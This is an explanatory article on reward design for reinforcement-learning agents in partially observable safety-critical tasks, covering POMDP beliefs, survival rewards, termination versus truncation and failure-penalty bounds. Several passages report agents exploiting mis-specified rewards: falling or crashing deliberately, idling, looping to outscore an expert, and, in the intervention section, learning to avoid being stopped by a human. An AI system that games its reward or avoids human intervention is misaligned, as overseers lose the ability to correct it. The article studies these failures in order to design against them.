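# Reward design for reinforcement learning agents in partially observable safety-critical tasks

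## What is being designed, and for what kind of agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Reward design is the choice of those numbers. In a safety-critical task, where some mistakes are irreversible, the designer has to choose the reward for success, the penalty for failure, and the reward or penalty for each step in between. The choice is harder when the agent's sensors show only part of the situation, because these values then also determine how long the agent keeps observing before it acts and how large a risk it takes.

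In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents on Obstacle, a small task that contains all the parts of the design problem. A robot must cross a six-by-six grid with fixed traps and reach an exit. Its starting cell is uncertain and its moves vary in length, so counting moves soon gives the wrong position. Its sensor helps little because it distinguishes only a trap, the exit, and everything else. The reward is 1000 for reaching the exit, −1000 for stepping into a trap, and −1 for each move. A run lasts at most 100 steps. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) describe a later version with four possible starting cells and five trap zones, in which a slip probability of 0.1 determines whether a move covers one cell or two.

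### Returns, episodes and time limits

The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. An episode is one run of the robot, from its start to the exit, a trap or the time limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that episode. A robot that gets out on its twentieth move has a return of 1000 − 20 = 980. One that hits a trap on its twelfth move has a return of −1012, and one that wanders safely until the time limit has a return of −100. Learning algorithms adjust the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average over all the starts, slips and observations that chance may produce. Their only information about how safety compares with success is the difference between returns, which here puts wandering 912 points above hitting the trap and 1080 below getting out.

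Many designers also apply a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, the exit bonus counts for 826 if the robot earns it on step 20 and for 370 on step 100. Discounting shrinks the penalty for a trap in the same proportion, so distant dangers count for less too. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, interpret the discounted sum as the expected total reward if every step had a probability of 1 − γ of ending the run. Carr and colleagues set γ to 1, so their returns are plain sums like the ones above.

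An episode terminates when the task itself is over, here at the exit or in a trap. It is truncated when a time limit cuts it off though it could have continued. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning tasks, explains why the learning algorithm must distinguish the two. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the expected return from there on. After termination no more rewards can follow, so the value is zero. After truncation the algorithm should use its own estimate of the last state's value in place of the missing rewards. Suppose the time limit stops the robot when it is one move, certain to succeed, from the exit. The correct value of that cell is 999. An algorithm that mistakes the truncation for a termination records zero, which lowers its estimates for other cells near the exit.

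Safety can also depend on whether an episode terminates or is truncated. In an example from Towers and colleagues, a racing car whose episode terminates at the finish line loses no reward by crossing it on a course that would end in a crash a moment later. Under truncation, it has to drive as if the race continued. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated one-legged robot on episodes of only 200 steps, treating the limit as truncation, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. When the time limit is a real part of the task, they argue, the agent needs the remaining time as an input. Otherwise, situations that differ only in the time left look identical to the agent, and the problem is partially observable even if the agent senses everything else.

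### Hidden state, history and belief

The robot on the grid lacks much more than a clock. The usual model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the formulation of Kaelbling and colleagues it consists of:

- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s
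- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o on arriving in s′ by action a
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected reward for action a in state s

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. For the robot, the state is essentially its cell, the actions are moves in four directions, and the observations are "trap", "exit" and "neither".

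All ordinary cells look alike, so an agent that reacted only to its latest observation would follow the same rule in each of them. The agent has to use its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far, so a policy in a POMDP maps histories to actions. Histories keep growing, but the agent can summarize what they imply about the present in a belief, which gives the probability b(s) of every state s given the history. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, knowing more about the past would not increase its expected reward.

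After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of reaching each state s′ after the action. The factor O(s′, a, o) scales that probability by how likely the observation is in s′, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new belief add up to 1.

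Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update on a corridor of four cells, which can stand for one row of the robot's grid. The goal is in the third cell. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west. A move into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. Only the goal cell looks different. The agent starts out equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4, moves east, and does not observe the goal.

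| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the move | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after moving east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Belief after observing "no goal" | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

For instance, the prediction for cell 2 is the 0.333 in cell 1 times the 0.9 chance that the move succeeds. The observation rules out cell 3, and dividing the other entries by their sum, 0.667, gives the last row. A second move east with the same observation changes the belief to 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is then probably at the eastern wall, past the goal, and should turn back.

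Throughout these updates the belief support, the set of states that the history leaves possible, stays the same: cells 1, 2 and 4. Tracking the support B requires knowing which transitions and observations can occur, without their probabilities:

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(s′, a, o) > 0 }

This requires the designer to know much less, but it gives a state with probability 0.1 the same weight as a state with probability one in a million.

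The expected reward of an action under a belief is the average Σₛ b(s)R(s, a), so it depends on the probabilities in the belief. Suppose that moving south from one of the robot's possible cells would put it in a trap, and that the belief gives this cell a probability of 0.1. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 1000 = 100, equal to the penalty for a hundred moves, not counting the lost chance of the exit bonus. If the trap penalty were 100, the expected penalty would equal that of only ten moves. By choosing the trap penalty, the designer also decides how long a detour or a search for a landmark is worth making.

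Few trained agents compute a belief explicitly. Updating a belief requires T and O, which the designer may not know, and is generally intractable in large or continuous state spaces, according to Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. The simplest substitute is frame stacking, which gives the agent its last few observations together. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) cites DQN, an agent that learned Atari video games from the last four frames, and its successor DRQN, which replaced the stack with a recurrent network. Frame stacking fails when the task requires an observation older than the oldest one in the stack. In a T-shaped maze where a cue at the start of a corridor of length L shows which way to turn at the end, the stack must hold L + 2 observations, according to *Beyond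 Sliding Windows* (2025).

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at each step from the previous list, the last action and the new observation. The belief update has the same form. Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether training makes the hidden state resemble a belief, using T-mazes and simulated mountain hikes where they could compute or approximate the true belief. As training went on, the hidden states carried more information about the belief, and agents whose networks captured more of it earned higher returns. Information about variables irrelevant to the best policy faded. The reward determines which variables are relevant, so it can also shape what the agent remembers. For example, if traps don't reduce the return, training may not preserve information about how near they are.

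*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear recurrence can reproduce the belief in logarithmic form when transitions are deterministic, and that it can identify the true state with an error that vanishes as transitions approach determinism.

Whether the memory itself needs training is less clear. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze recurrent networks at their random initial weights and trained only the layers around them. The agents could still recall information over hundreds of steps and did about as well as fully trained ones on most tasks. In such an agent, the reward affects how the policy reads the memory but not the memory's update rule. Among trained memories, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) has been the most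 popular. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) found it marginally better than transformers on a set of Atari games, though more tuning might have closed the gap.

### The parts of the reward

Obstacle uses three of the four kinds of reward that matter most in such tasks. The failure penalty is a negative reward the agent receives once, when it enters a failure state. In Obstacle, this is −1000 for entering a trap. The completion bonus is a positive reward the agent receives once, when it finishes the task, which here is +1000 for reaching the exit. The step cost is a negative reward for each step, meant to hurry the agent. Obstacle's step cost is −1 per move, so a twenty-move route to the exit earns 10 points more than a thirty-move route.

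The fourth kind is the survival reward, a positive reward for each step on which the agent has not failed. If the designer replaced the robot's step cost with a survival reward of +1, a hundred steps of safe wandering would return +100, and reaching the exit on move 90 would score higher than reaching it on move 20. Simulated walking tasks often include such a reward, and Pardo and colleagues saw one agent learn to collect it by staying in place. If an agent receives a survival reward and a step cost on the same steps, it responds only to the difference between them.

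Sparse rewards come only at rare events such as success or failure, while dense rewards come at most steps. Obstacle is effectively a sparse task because its step cost, though present on every move, is the same everywhere and doesn't indicate where the exit is. Carr and colleagues also built a dense version, in which the reward depends on the robot's distance from the exit. The simulator can compute that distance because it has the robot's true position, which the robot's sensor does not reveal.

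### Three ways to make the agent safe

Reward engineering encodes safety in the reward itself, as Obstacle does with its −1000. The agent then weighs danger against all other rewards and penalties, and takes the risk wherever doing so gives a higher expected return.

Constrained training counts safety costs, such as entries into traps, separately from the reward. It maximises the expected return J(π) over policies π whose expected cost J_c(π) is at most a limit d (notation from Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*).

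Shielding blocks unsafe actions at runtime, whatever the reward is. A shield for the robot would use the belief support to identify moves that could end in a trap and remove them before the agent chooses.

A constraint or a shield does some of what the failure penalty would otherwise do, but the rest of the reward still has to be right. A constraint only determines which policies are acceptable. A policy that avoids the traps by never going near the exit satisfies any limit on trap entries, so the completion bonus and the step cost have to make the crossing worthwhile. A common way of solving the constrained problem also reintroduces the penalty by maximising r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost, and λ is a weight that increases for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. How large λ must become depends on how much the other rewards offer for taking the risk.

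A shield restricts which actions an agent can take but does not rank the permitted ones. Carr and colleagues prove that a shielded agent eventually reaches its goal if it keeps trying every permitted action, but they do not bound the number of steps. In their Evade task, where the agent has to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot, random choice among the permitted actions succeeded only 8% of the time, against about 1% with no shield. Any improvement on that 8% has to come from learning, and therefore from the reward. The shield's protection also depends on a model that contains every transition that can occur. If the model omits one, the shield may permit a fatal action, and only the failure penalty then discourages the agent from taking it.

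## When does an agent finish the task, wait, or fail quickly?

An agent in a task like Obstacle can attempt the task and risk failure, stay somewhere safe until the time limit, or fail immediately to end the episode. Even ordinary rewards can make immediate failure the option with the highest return.

### The returns of the three behaviours

Suppose that every step brings a reward s, which is positive for a survival reward and negative for a step cost. Finishing adds a bonus B, failing subtracts a penalty P, and the time limit is T steps. An attempt takes k steps, whether it ends well or badly, and succeeds with probability q. Failing at once takes one step. Without discounting, the expected returns are:

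- attempt: sk + qB − (1 − q)P
- wait: sT
- fail at once: s − P

Attempting therefore beats waiting when

qB − (1 − q)P > s(T − k)

The left side is what the end of the attempt brings on average, and the right side is what the agent would collect by waiting through the T − k steps that the attempt leaves unused. Attempting beats failing at once when

q(B + P) > −s(k − 1)

Here the attempt gives the agent a chance q of getting the bonus instead of the penalty, but it takes k − 1 more steps. The table shows four cases with B = 10, T = 100 and k = 10, with the best return in bold.

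| Step reward s | Penalty P | Success probability q | Attempt | Wait | Fail at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10 | 0.9 | 18 | **100** | −9 |
| −1 | 10 | 0.9 | **−2** | −100 | −11 |
| −1 | 1000 | 0.9 | −101 | **−100** | −1001 |
| −1 | 10 | 0.3 | −14 | −100 | **−11** |

With a survival reward of 1, the agent waits, even though it would succeed nine times out of ten if it attempted the task. The bonus would have to exceed 101 to make finishing worthwhile. With a step cost of 1 instead, the agent attempts the task. But if the designer then raises the penalty P above 990 to improve safety, waiting becomes the best option again. At P = 1000, waiting is better by one point.

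When the task is harder and q falls to 0.3, the step cost makes failing immediately the best of the three behaviours. Raising the penalty to between 20 and about 133 makes attempting the task the best choice, even though the attempt fails 70% of the time. Waiting is best only when the penalty is above about 133.

Real agents usually have several ways to attempt a task. Suppose a slower route takes 30 steps and succeeds with probability 0.99. With s = −1 and P = 1000, its return is −30.1, far better than the −100 for waiting, so the large penalty leads the agent to take the slower route instead of waiting. With P = 10, the agent would still take the quick route, because the extra nine percentage points of safety add less to the return than the 20 extra steps subtract. A large penalty leads to care rather than inaction only if a safe enough route exists and the agent finds it during training.

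In Obstacle, B and P are both 1000, s is −1 and T is 100. A 20-step attempt beats wandering safely when q is above 0.46 and walking into a trap when q is above 0.0095. Failing deliberately is therefore almost never the best choice, but a robot that is unsure of its position may do best to wander.

The step reward also changes how much an agent loses by failing. An agent that fails at step t gives up the rewards of the remaining T − t steps, so failing lowers its return by P + s(T − t) compared with waiting. With T = 100, P = 10 and s = +1, failing on the first step lowers the return by 109. With s = −1, it raises the return by 89, because the agent avoids 99 steps of negative reward and loses only 10. A survival reward therefore increases the effective failure penalty, most of all at the start of the episode, while a step penalty reduces it.

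### Why adding a constant changes the best policy

The first two rows of the table differ only in that the designer has added 2 to the reward of every step. This adds 20 to the return for attempting the task, 200 for waiting and 2 for failing at once. In general, adding c to every reward raises the return of an episode of length L by cL. This doesn't change the ranking of policies if all episodes have the same length. If lengths vary, it favours longer episodes when c is positive and shorter ones when c is negative. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with a task in which the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. If the designer changes the −1 to +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal.

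Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, measured how much damage such a shift can do. In one task, agents had to balance a simulated double pendulum, with rewards that are normally positive. Kobayashi subtracted 10 from each reward, which made them all negative, and trained two algorithms with the usual rule that the value after termination is zero. The agents learned to let the pendulum fall, and their mean returns, measured with the original rewards, dropped from 5,501 to 36 for one algorithm and from 8,662 to 36 for the other.

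Kobayashi attributes this to how the algorithms handle termination, because adding a constant to the reward should not change the best policy in theory. That holds only if the constant continues after the episode ends. When the reward after a fall is zero, each further step of balancing adds negative reward and falling prevents any more, so falling quickly can be the best policy under the shifted rewards. Kobayashi's remedy sets the value after termination deliberately low, which amounts to adding a failure penalty. It brought the two returns under negative rewards back up to 6,020 and 8,132.

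Kobayashi found the same behaviour on hardware, in a chain of five motorised joints that hung from a bar and was trained to swing in time. All rewards were negative, and an episode ended in failure when a motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the value after termination was set to zero, the robot learned to exceed the current limit as fast as possible.

A reward learned from human judgements may contain an unknown constant. People typically compare two clips of equal length, and adding the same constant to the reward at every step leaves the comparison unchanged. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that this arbitrary constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable. It addresses the problem by extending each finished episode with imaginary steps worth zero, which gives the data a fixed point of comparison. *Reward Learning with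 Trees* (2022) instead sets the sign of the rewards by hand, making them all negative in a landing task because episodes there usually ended in success.

*Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends lowering the terminal state's value when rewards are positive, so that the agent stays away from that state, and raising it when rewards are negative, so that the agent gets there quickly. This advice suits tasks with one kind of ending. If an episode can end in an exit or a trap, raising the value of both would also reward the agent for entering the trap, so B and P need separate settings.

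### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, ran into both problems without choosing a survival reward or a step cost. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that each of the agent's steps came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative. The reward is zero after the episode ends, so the positive formula acts as a survival reward and the negative one as a step cost, regardless of what the expert did.

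*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a three-state example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator could instead go back from state 2 to state 1 once before following the expert's path to the goal. With the positive formula, the step from state 1 to state 2 earns about 0.3, the step to the goal about 0.477, and the step back roughly zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path returns 0.77 and the detour returns 1.06, so the imitator scores higher by looping than by copying the expert.

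Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the tendency to prolong an episode survival bias and the tendency to end it early termination bias. They analysed an agent that follows the expert until just before the goal and then alternates between expert and non-expert actions, earning a reward on every second step. This gives a higher return than finishing when γ > 1 − γ², which holds for any discount factor γ above about 0.618, and so for nearly all those used in practice.

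Termination bias can go unnoticed when an episode can end only in success, because an agent that rushes to finish then looks competent. Jena and colleagues therefore used grid tasks that could also end badly, such as by stepping in lava or opening the wrong door. Agents settled on poor policies there both with the negative formula and with the remedy of Kostrikov and colleagues, which is to learn a reward for the state after the end of the episode. According to Jena and colleagues, that remedy does not distinguish between endings, so an agent may earn the reward for finishing even if it finishes in the wrong way. However, they tested their own adaptation of the remedy, with three training runs per setting.

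Their alternative reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, and it did better in the tasks with bad endings. Their argument for it assumes a discriminator that identifies expert actions perfectly. Kostrikov and colleagues had already objected to this reward because the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert early in training, which makes most rewards negative, and agents commonly learn to end their episodes early. A reward that is balanced at the end of training may therefore still be biased at the beginning, when the agent's behaviour is taking shape.

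The bias toward continuing or ending an episode can even depend on which implementation of an algorithm is used. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small test tasks in which the agent can either move back and forth until the time limit or end the episode. Each step earns +1 in the first task, so the agent should stay, and −1 in the second, so it should leave. Of three implementations of the same imitation algorithm, two matched the expert in the first task but did worse than random in the second, while the third showed the reverse pattern. A designer can run such a pair of tests in minutes before trusting a result on a larger task.

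### A walking figure with survival rewards of 0, 1 and 5

*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) is the best-known demonstration with an explicit survival reward. It trained a simulated two-legged figure that earned reward for moving forward, with smaller deductions for effort and collisions, plus a survival reward of 0, 1 or 5 for each time step on which it had not fallen. Each setting was trained ten times and scored without the survival reward. With 0 the figure fell forward, with 1 it learned to walk, and with 5 it balanced on the spot without taking a step.

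A perfect walker would also collect the survival reward, so standing still is not the best possible policy even when that reward is 5. Reda and colleagues describe both failures as local minima, meaning policies that small changes do not improve. To see roughly how a large survival reward creates one, suppose that walking adds 1 per step, but a half-trained walker has a 1% chance of falling on each step, while a standing figure never falls. The discount factor is 0.99, as in the experiment.

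| Survival reward | Value of clumsy walking | Value of standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 100.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 302 | 500 |

With a survival reward of 5, the figure loses so much future reward by falling that walking isn't worth the risk until it becomes much steadier, which it can't do without practising. Without a survival reward, the figure loses only the reward for forward movement it might have made later, and it earns some reward immediately by lunging forward.

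Designers still use the survival reward. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to move, adds a constant reward at each step to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. Locomotion rewards often contain many small deductions, and if these made the reward for a typical step negative, the robot would minimize its total penalty by falling, as Kobayashi's pendulum does.

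### Time limits that are not endings

The return sT for waiting assumes that nothing comes after step T, which is wrong if the time limit only truncates the episode. Pardo and colleagues write the target towards which the algorithm moves its value estimate as

y = r at a termination, and y = r + γv(s′) otherwise, including at a time limit

where v(s′) is the current estimate for the next state. An algorithm that uses y = r at time limits as well gets two conflicting targets for the same state and ends up with something like their average.

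Recording the time limit as a termination can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose the waiting agent has a step cost of 1, a limit of T = 100 steps and γ = 0.99, and cannot sense the time. Pardo and colleagues observe that if an agent stays in one state for a whole episode, the episode ends there with a probability of 1/T per step. The agent's value estimate then satisfies v = −1 + 0.99 × 0.99v, which gives v ≈ −50. If the task continues after the limit, the correct value is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. The attempt from the third row of the table, with P = 1000, has a discounted return of about −93. So with the same rewards, the agent waits if the algorithm records the time limit as a termination, and attempts the task if the algorithm handles the limit correctly.

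Pardo and colleagues found three different policies under the same rewards in a small grid with a three-step time limit. Reaching one corner gave a reward of 50, and reaching the opposite corner gave 20. Each move had a penalty of 1, and standing still had none. An agent that treated the time limit as a termination and could not observe the remaining time always headed for the nearer corner, even when it could not arrive in time. An agent that observed the remaining time stood still when both corners were out of reach. An agent whose algorithm treated the limit as truncation headed for the corner with the reward of 50.

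An agent that knows the remaining time may also take more risk near the end. In another of their examples, a car stuck behind a queue must reach an exit, which brings the only reward. Staying in the queue advances the car one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking advances it one place with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1. With one place to go and one step left, overtaking is better because it reaches the exit with probability 0.8 rather than 0.5. With two steps left, staying first and overtaking only if that fails is better because it reaches the exit with probability 0.9, compared with 0.88 for overtaking immediately.

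When Pardo and colleagues gave a one-legged robot its remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain a little distance. This is a good policy if the task really ends at the limit, but if the robot has to keep going afterwards, it will have fallen.

Correct handling of truncation is now standard. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as ordinary practice, and *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast GPU routines, builds it in. After a truncation, the library needs the continuation value as a separate input because the next entry in memory belongs to a new episode. The mistake still occurs elsewhere. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) deals with robot arms whose recorded attempts ran out of time. Evaluators who assume such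 an attempt would never have reached the goal underestimate the policy.

### Collisions and interventions as endings

Designers often end an episode at a collision because the simulator has to restart anyway. In *ReBound* (2026), Honda, Kada and Hosogaya show that this choice adds a penalty that isn't in the reward function. They trained a one-tenth-scale racing car whose only sensors were a laser scanner, a motion sensor and wheel encoders. A single reading does not reveal how the car is sliding, so the agent received the last three readings. The reward was the car's speed minus a collision penalty proportional to speed. After a collision, a separate controller backed the car away from the wall and driving continued.

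If the algorithm records the collision as a termination, the car loses all the reward it would have earned after recovering. On one track, ordinary driving had a value of about 26, so this unwritten penalty was much larger than the written collision penalty, which could not exceed 3 at the speed limit. If the algorithm instead treats the collision as a timeout and continues as though recovery were instant, the time spent backing away is not penalized. ReBound discounts the value after recovery by the time recovery took. Recovery lasted 38 steps on average, so with γ = 0.99 the car keeps 68% of the later value.

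| Simulated track | Collision as termination | Collision as timeout | ReBound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabTrack | 52.9 (70%) | 11.1 (100%) | 139.7 (3%) |
| Moscow Raceway | 136.3 (87%) | 84.5 (100%) | 234.8 (30%) |
| Oschersleben | 161.9 (73%) | 52.7 (100%) | 220.7 (33%) |

The figures are average returns, with the share of test runs that ended in a collision in brackets. The timeout version drove too aggressively, as expected. More surprisingly, the version with the largest effective penalty also crashed often. A harsher penalty helps little if the agent cannot learn where it applies. Honda and colleagues explain that this version's values have to drop almost to zero just before a collision, and that the network smoothed out the drop, exactly where accuracy mattered most.

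ReBound also subtracts the average reward from every step to stabilise learning. Without this subtraction, the new treatment of collisions did not beat the termination version on any of the three tracks. With a different learning algorithm, the new treatment helped on two tracks and hurt on the third. On the real car, with one training run per method, average speed rose from 1.36 to 2.00 metres per second. The approach assumes that the car survives its collisions, so it does not apply to irreversible failures.

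Human interventions raise the same question. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can stop a robot mid-task. When the algorithm recorded each stop as a termination, the robot learned to avoid being stopped even with the added reward fixed at zero, and its success rate collapsed. Termination itself acted as a penalty because the robot lost all the reward it could have received afterwards. The fix was again to treat the stop as a truncation.

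Failures that do end an episode can distort learning in the other direction. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn which actions lead to a goal by comparing the futures that followed them. An action that often ends in a crash leaves fewer futures to compare, so an algorithm that uses only the relative frequency of those that remain will overestimate the action. Weighting each estimate by the chance of surviving improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and locomotion tasks. The only safety information this method needed was whether an episode had ended in failure.

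### Goal rewards for agents with hidden state

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had to choose such rewards for a collection of partially observable tasks. They train a recurrent network and extract a finite-state controller, a small policy whose memory consists of a few numbered nodes. A verification program can compute exactly how well such a controller performs. The tasks came with a formal objective but no reward suited to learning, so the researchers wrote their own rewards for training and used the original objective for evaluation.

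| Task | Reward for reaching the goal | Multiplier on the task's own rewards | Reward at truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal with the highest probability | 40 | none | none |
| Collect as much reward as possible on the way | 1 | 10 | none |
| Keep costs as low as possible on the way | 2 | −10 | none |
| Avoid | 400 | −1 | −10 |
| Obstacles | 360 | −1 | 0 |
| Rover | 160 | 1 | 0 |

The simplest case is the reward of 40 with s = 0 and P = 0. The expected undiscounted return is then 40q, where q is the probability of success, so the agent maximises q. On a large version of the Evade task, the trained networks reached the goal with probability 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a controller from a leading planning program. But a crash and a timeout are equally bad under this reward, so an agent that has no chance left of reaching the goal has no reason to stay safe.

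The last three rows are for tasks in which one controller must cope with many variants of the environment, up to 12,000 of them, and may not be able to reach the goal in all of them. Hudák and colleagues report that performance depended strongly on the goal reward. If it was too small, the agent might do nothing, and if it was too large, the agent might ignore important aspects of the task. They base this on design experience and give no measurements at different settings, but it is what one would expect from the inequalities. When qB is smaller than the penalties for an attempt, idling is better. When B is very large, small differences in q outweigh everything else. Suppose that one route incurs penalties of 10 and succeeds with probability 0.95, and another incurs penalties of 60 and succeeds with probability 0.99. With B = 360, the first route is better, because the extra four percentage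 points are worth only about 14, less than the 50 in additional penalties. With B = 3600, they are worth 144, so the agent takes the second route.

Hudák and colleagues gave no negative reward for failure because, in their experience, penalizing failure usually makes policies too conservative, as in the third row of the first table. The bonus alone must then discourage deliberate failure, which requires qB > −s(k − 1). With B = 360, a step penalty of 1 and a ten-step attempt, any success probability above 0.025 is enough.

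The −10 reward at truncation in Avoid makes idling less attractive without adding a penalty for failure. In a safety-critical task where failure ends the episode, an agent that cannot finish in time would earn a higher return by crashing before the time limit than by reaching it safely, unless the failure penalty exceeds the truncation penalty plus the step costs that crashing would save.

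## How large must a failure penalty be?

In the comparisons so far, the best size for the failure penalty P depended on which routes the agent had and how often they succeeded. For an agent that observes the whole state, more general results give a threshold for P above which the policy with the highest return is also safe. The threshold depends mainly on how long failure takes to occur and, when outcomes are random, on how much the agent's actions change the chance of failure.

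### States that are already lost

A car driving fast towards a pedestrian a few metres away has not hit anyone yet, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such a state irrecoverable because it is not itself a failure, but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. A designer can usually list the failure states, but listing the irrecoverable ones requires knowing how the system moves, for instance how quickly the car can stop.

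In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) work with the opposite set, the viability kernel, which contains every state from which some policy avoids failure forever. Once the agent leaves the kernel, it fails within a finite time whatever it does next. The penalty must therefore deter the action that leaves the kernel, although the agent receives it only at failure. This means the discounted penalty has to outweigh everything the agent can gain between leaving the kernel and failing.

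### A bound from the time to failure

Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient penalty from this delay. In their formulation, the agent receives −C at failure and on every later step forever, which has the same discounted value as a single penalty of P = C/(1 − γ) at failure. They assume that all ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max and that transitions are deterministic.

Suppose that an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, whatever the agent does afterwards. At best, the agent collects r_max on each of those H steps and then −C for ever, so its return is at most

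[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action keeps the agent in the viability kernel, where it can stay. At worst it collects r_min on every step, so its return is at least

r_min / (1 − γ)

The safe action is certain to be better if the second amount exceeds the first. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives the condition

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The table applies it to rewards between 0 and 1.

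| Steps to failure H | Discount factor γ | Charge per step C | Equivalent single penalty P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 37,600 | 376,000 |

With γ = 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003% of its size, so the designer has to multiply it by about 38,000 to restore its effect. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is only 2.7.

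Step costs raise the threshold because failure stops them from accumulating. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1, the required P for H = 100 and γ = 0.99 rises from 173 to 273.

The bound is cautious because it compares the best imaginable path to failure with the worst imaginable safe life, so a smaller penalty often suffices. It also assumes that the agent can predict the consequences of its actions. Thomas and colleagues relax this assumption in a further theorem, where the agent's model predicts a set of possible next states that always contains the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in the set. In any state where some action has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ) under this rule, the agent picks a safe action.

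Their practical algorithm learns several models of the dynamics, simulates ten steps ahead, and recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, for which failure meant falling over or, in one case, touching the ground with the head. They removed the survival reward where the standard task included one, because it would have encoded part of the safety goal. The algorithm earned similar or higher returns than several safe-learning methods that had no model of the dynamics, with far fewer failures. Using the models' worst prediction made the agent too cautious to explore, so the tested version used their average prediction, which the theorem doesn't cover.

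### Why a larger penalty leaves the best policy unchanged

Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite threshold P* exists, and that above it every optimal policy avoids failure and also earns the highest return that any safe policy can earn. Their formula for tasks with separate time steps is

P* = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + Δ/γ − V_min] / γᵀ

Here T is the longest time to failure from any state outside the kernel, and R is the highest reward available there. Δ is the highest reward for an action that ends outside the kernel minus the lowest reward for one that ends inside it. V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel for an agent that stays safe. With rewards between 0 and 1, T = 100, γ = 0.99 and V_min = 0, the formula gives about 177, close to the 173 above.

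Raising the penalty beyond P* does not change the optimal policy. An agent that starts inside the kernel and never leaves it never receives the penalty, so P does not affect the value of its actions. A larger penalty lowers only the values of states outside the kernel.

Dividing by γᵀ makes the threshold grow exponentially with T. This is the same as multiplying by e^(T/τ), where τ is the agent's horizon, the number of steps over which discounting shrinks a reward to about 37% of its size. The horizon is about 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 9.5 steps for γ = 0.9, so a failure 100 steps away is about one horizon away for the first agent and more than ten for the second.

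The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- A single limit T bounds the time to failure from every state outside the kernel.
- Rewards are bounded, and the agent starts inside the kernel.
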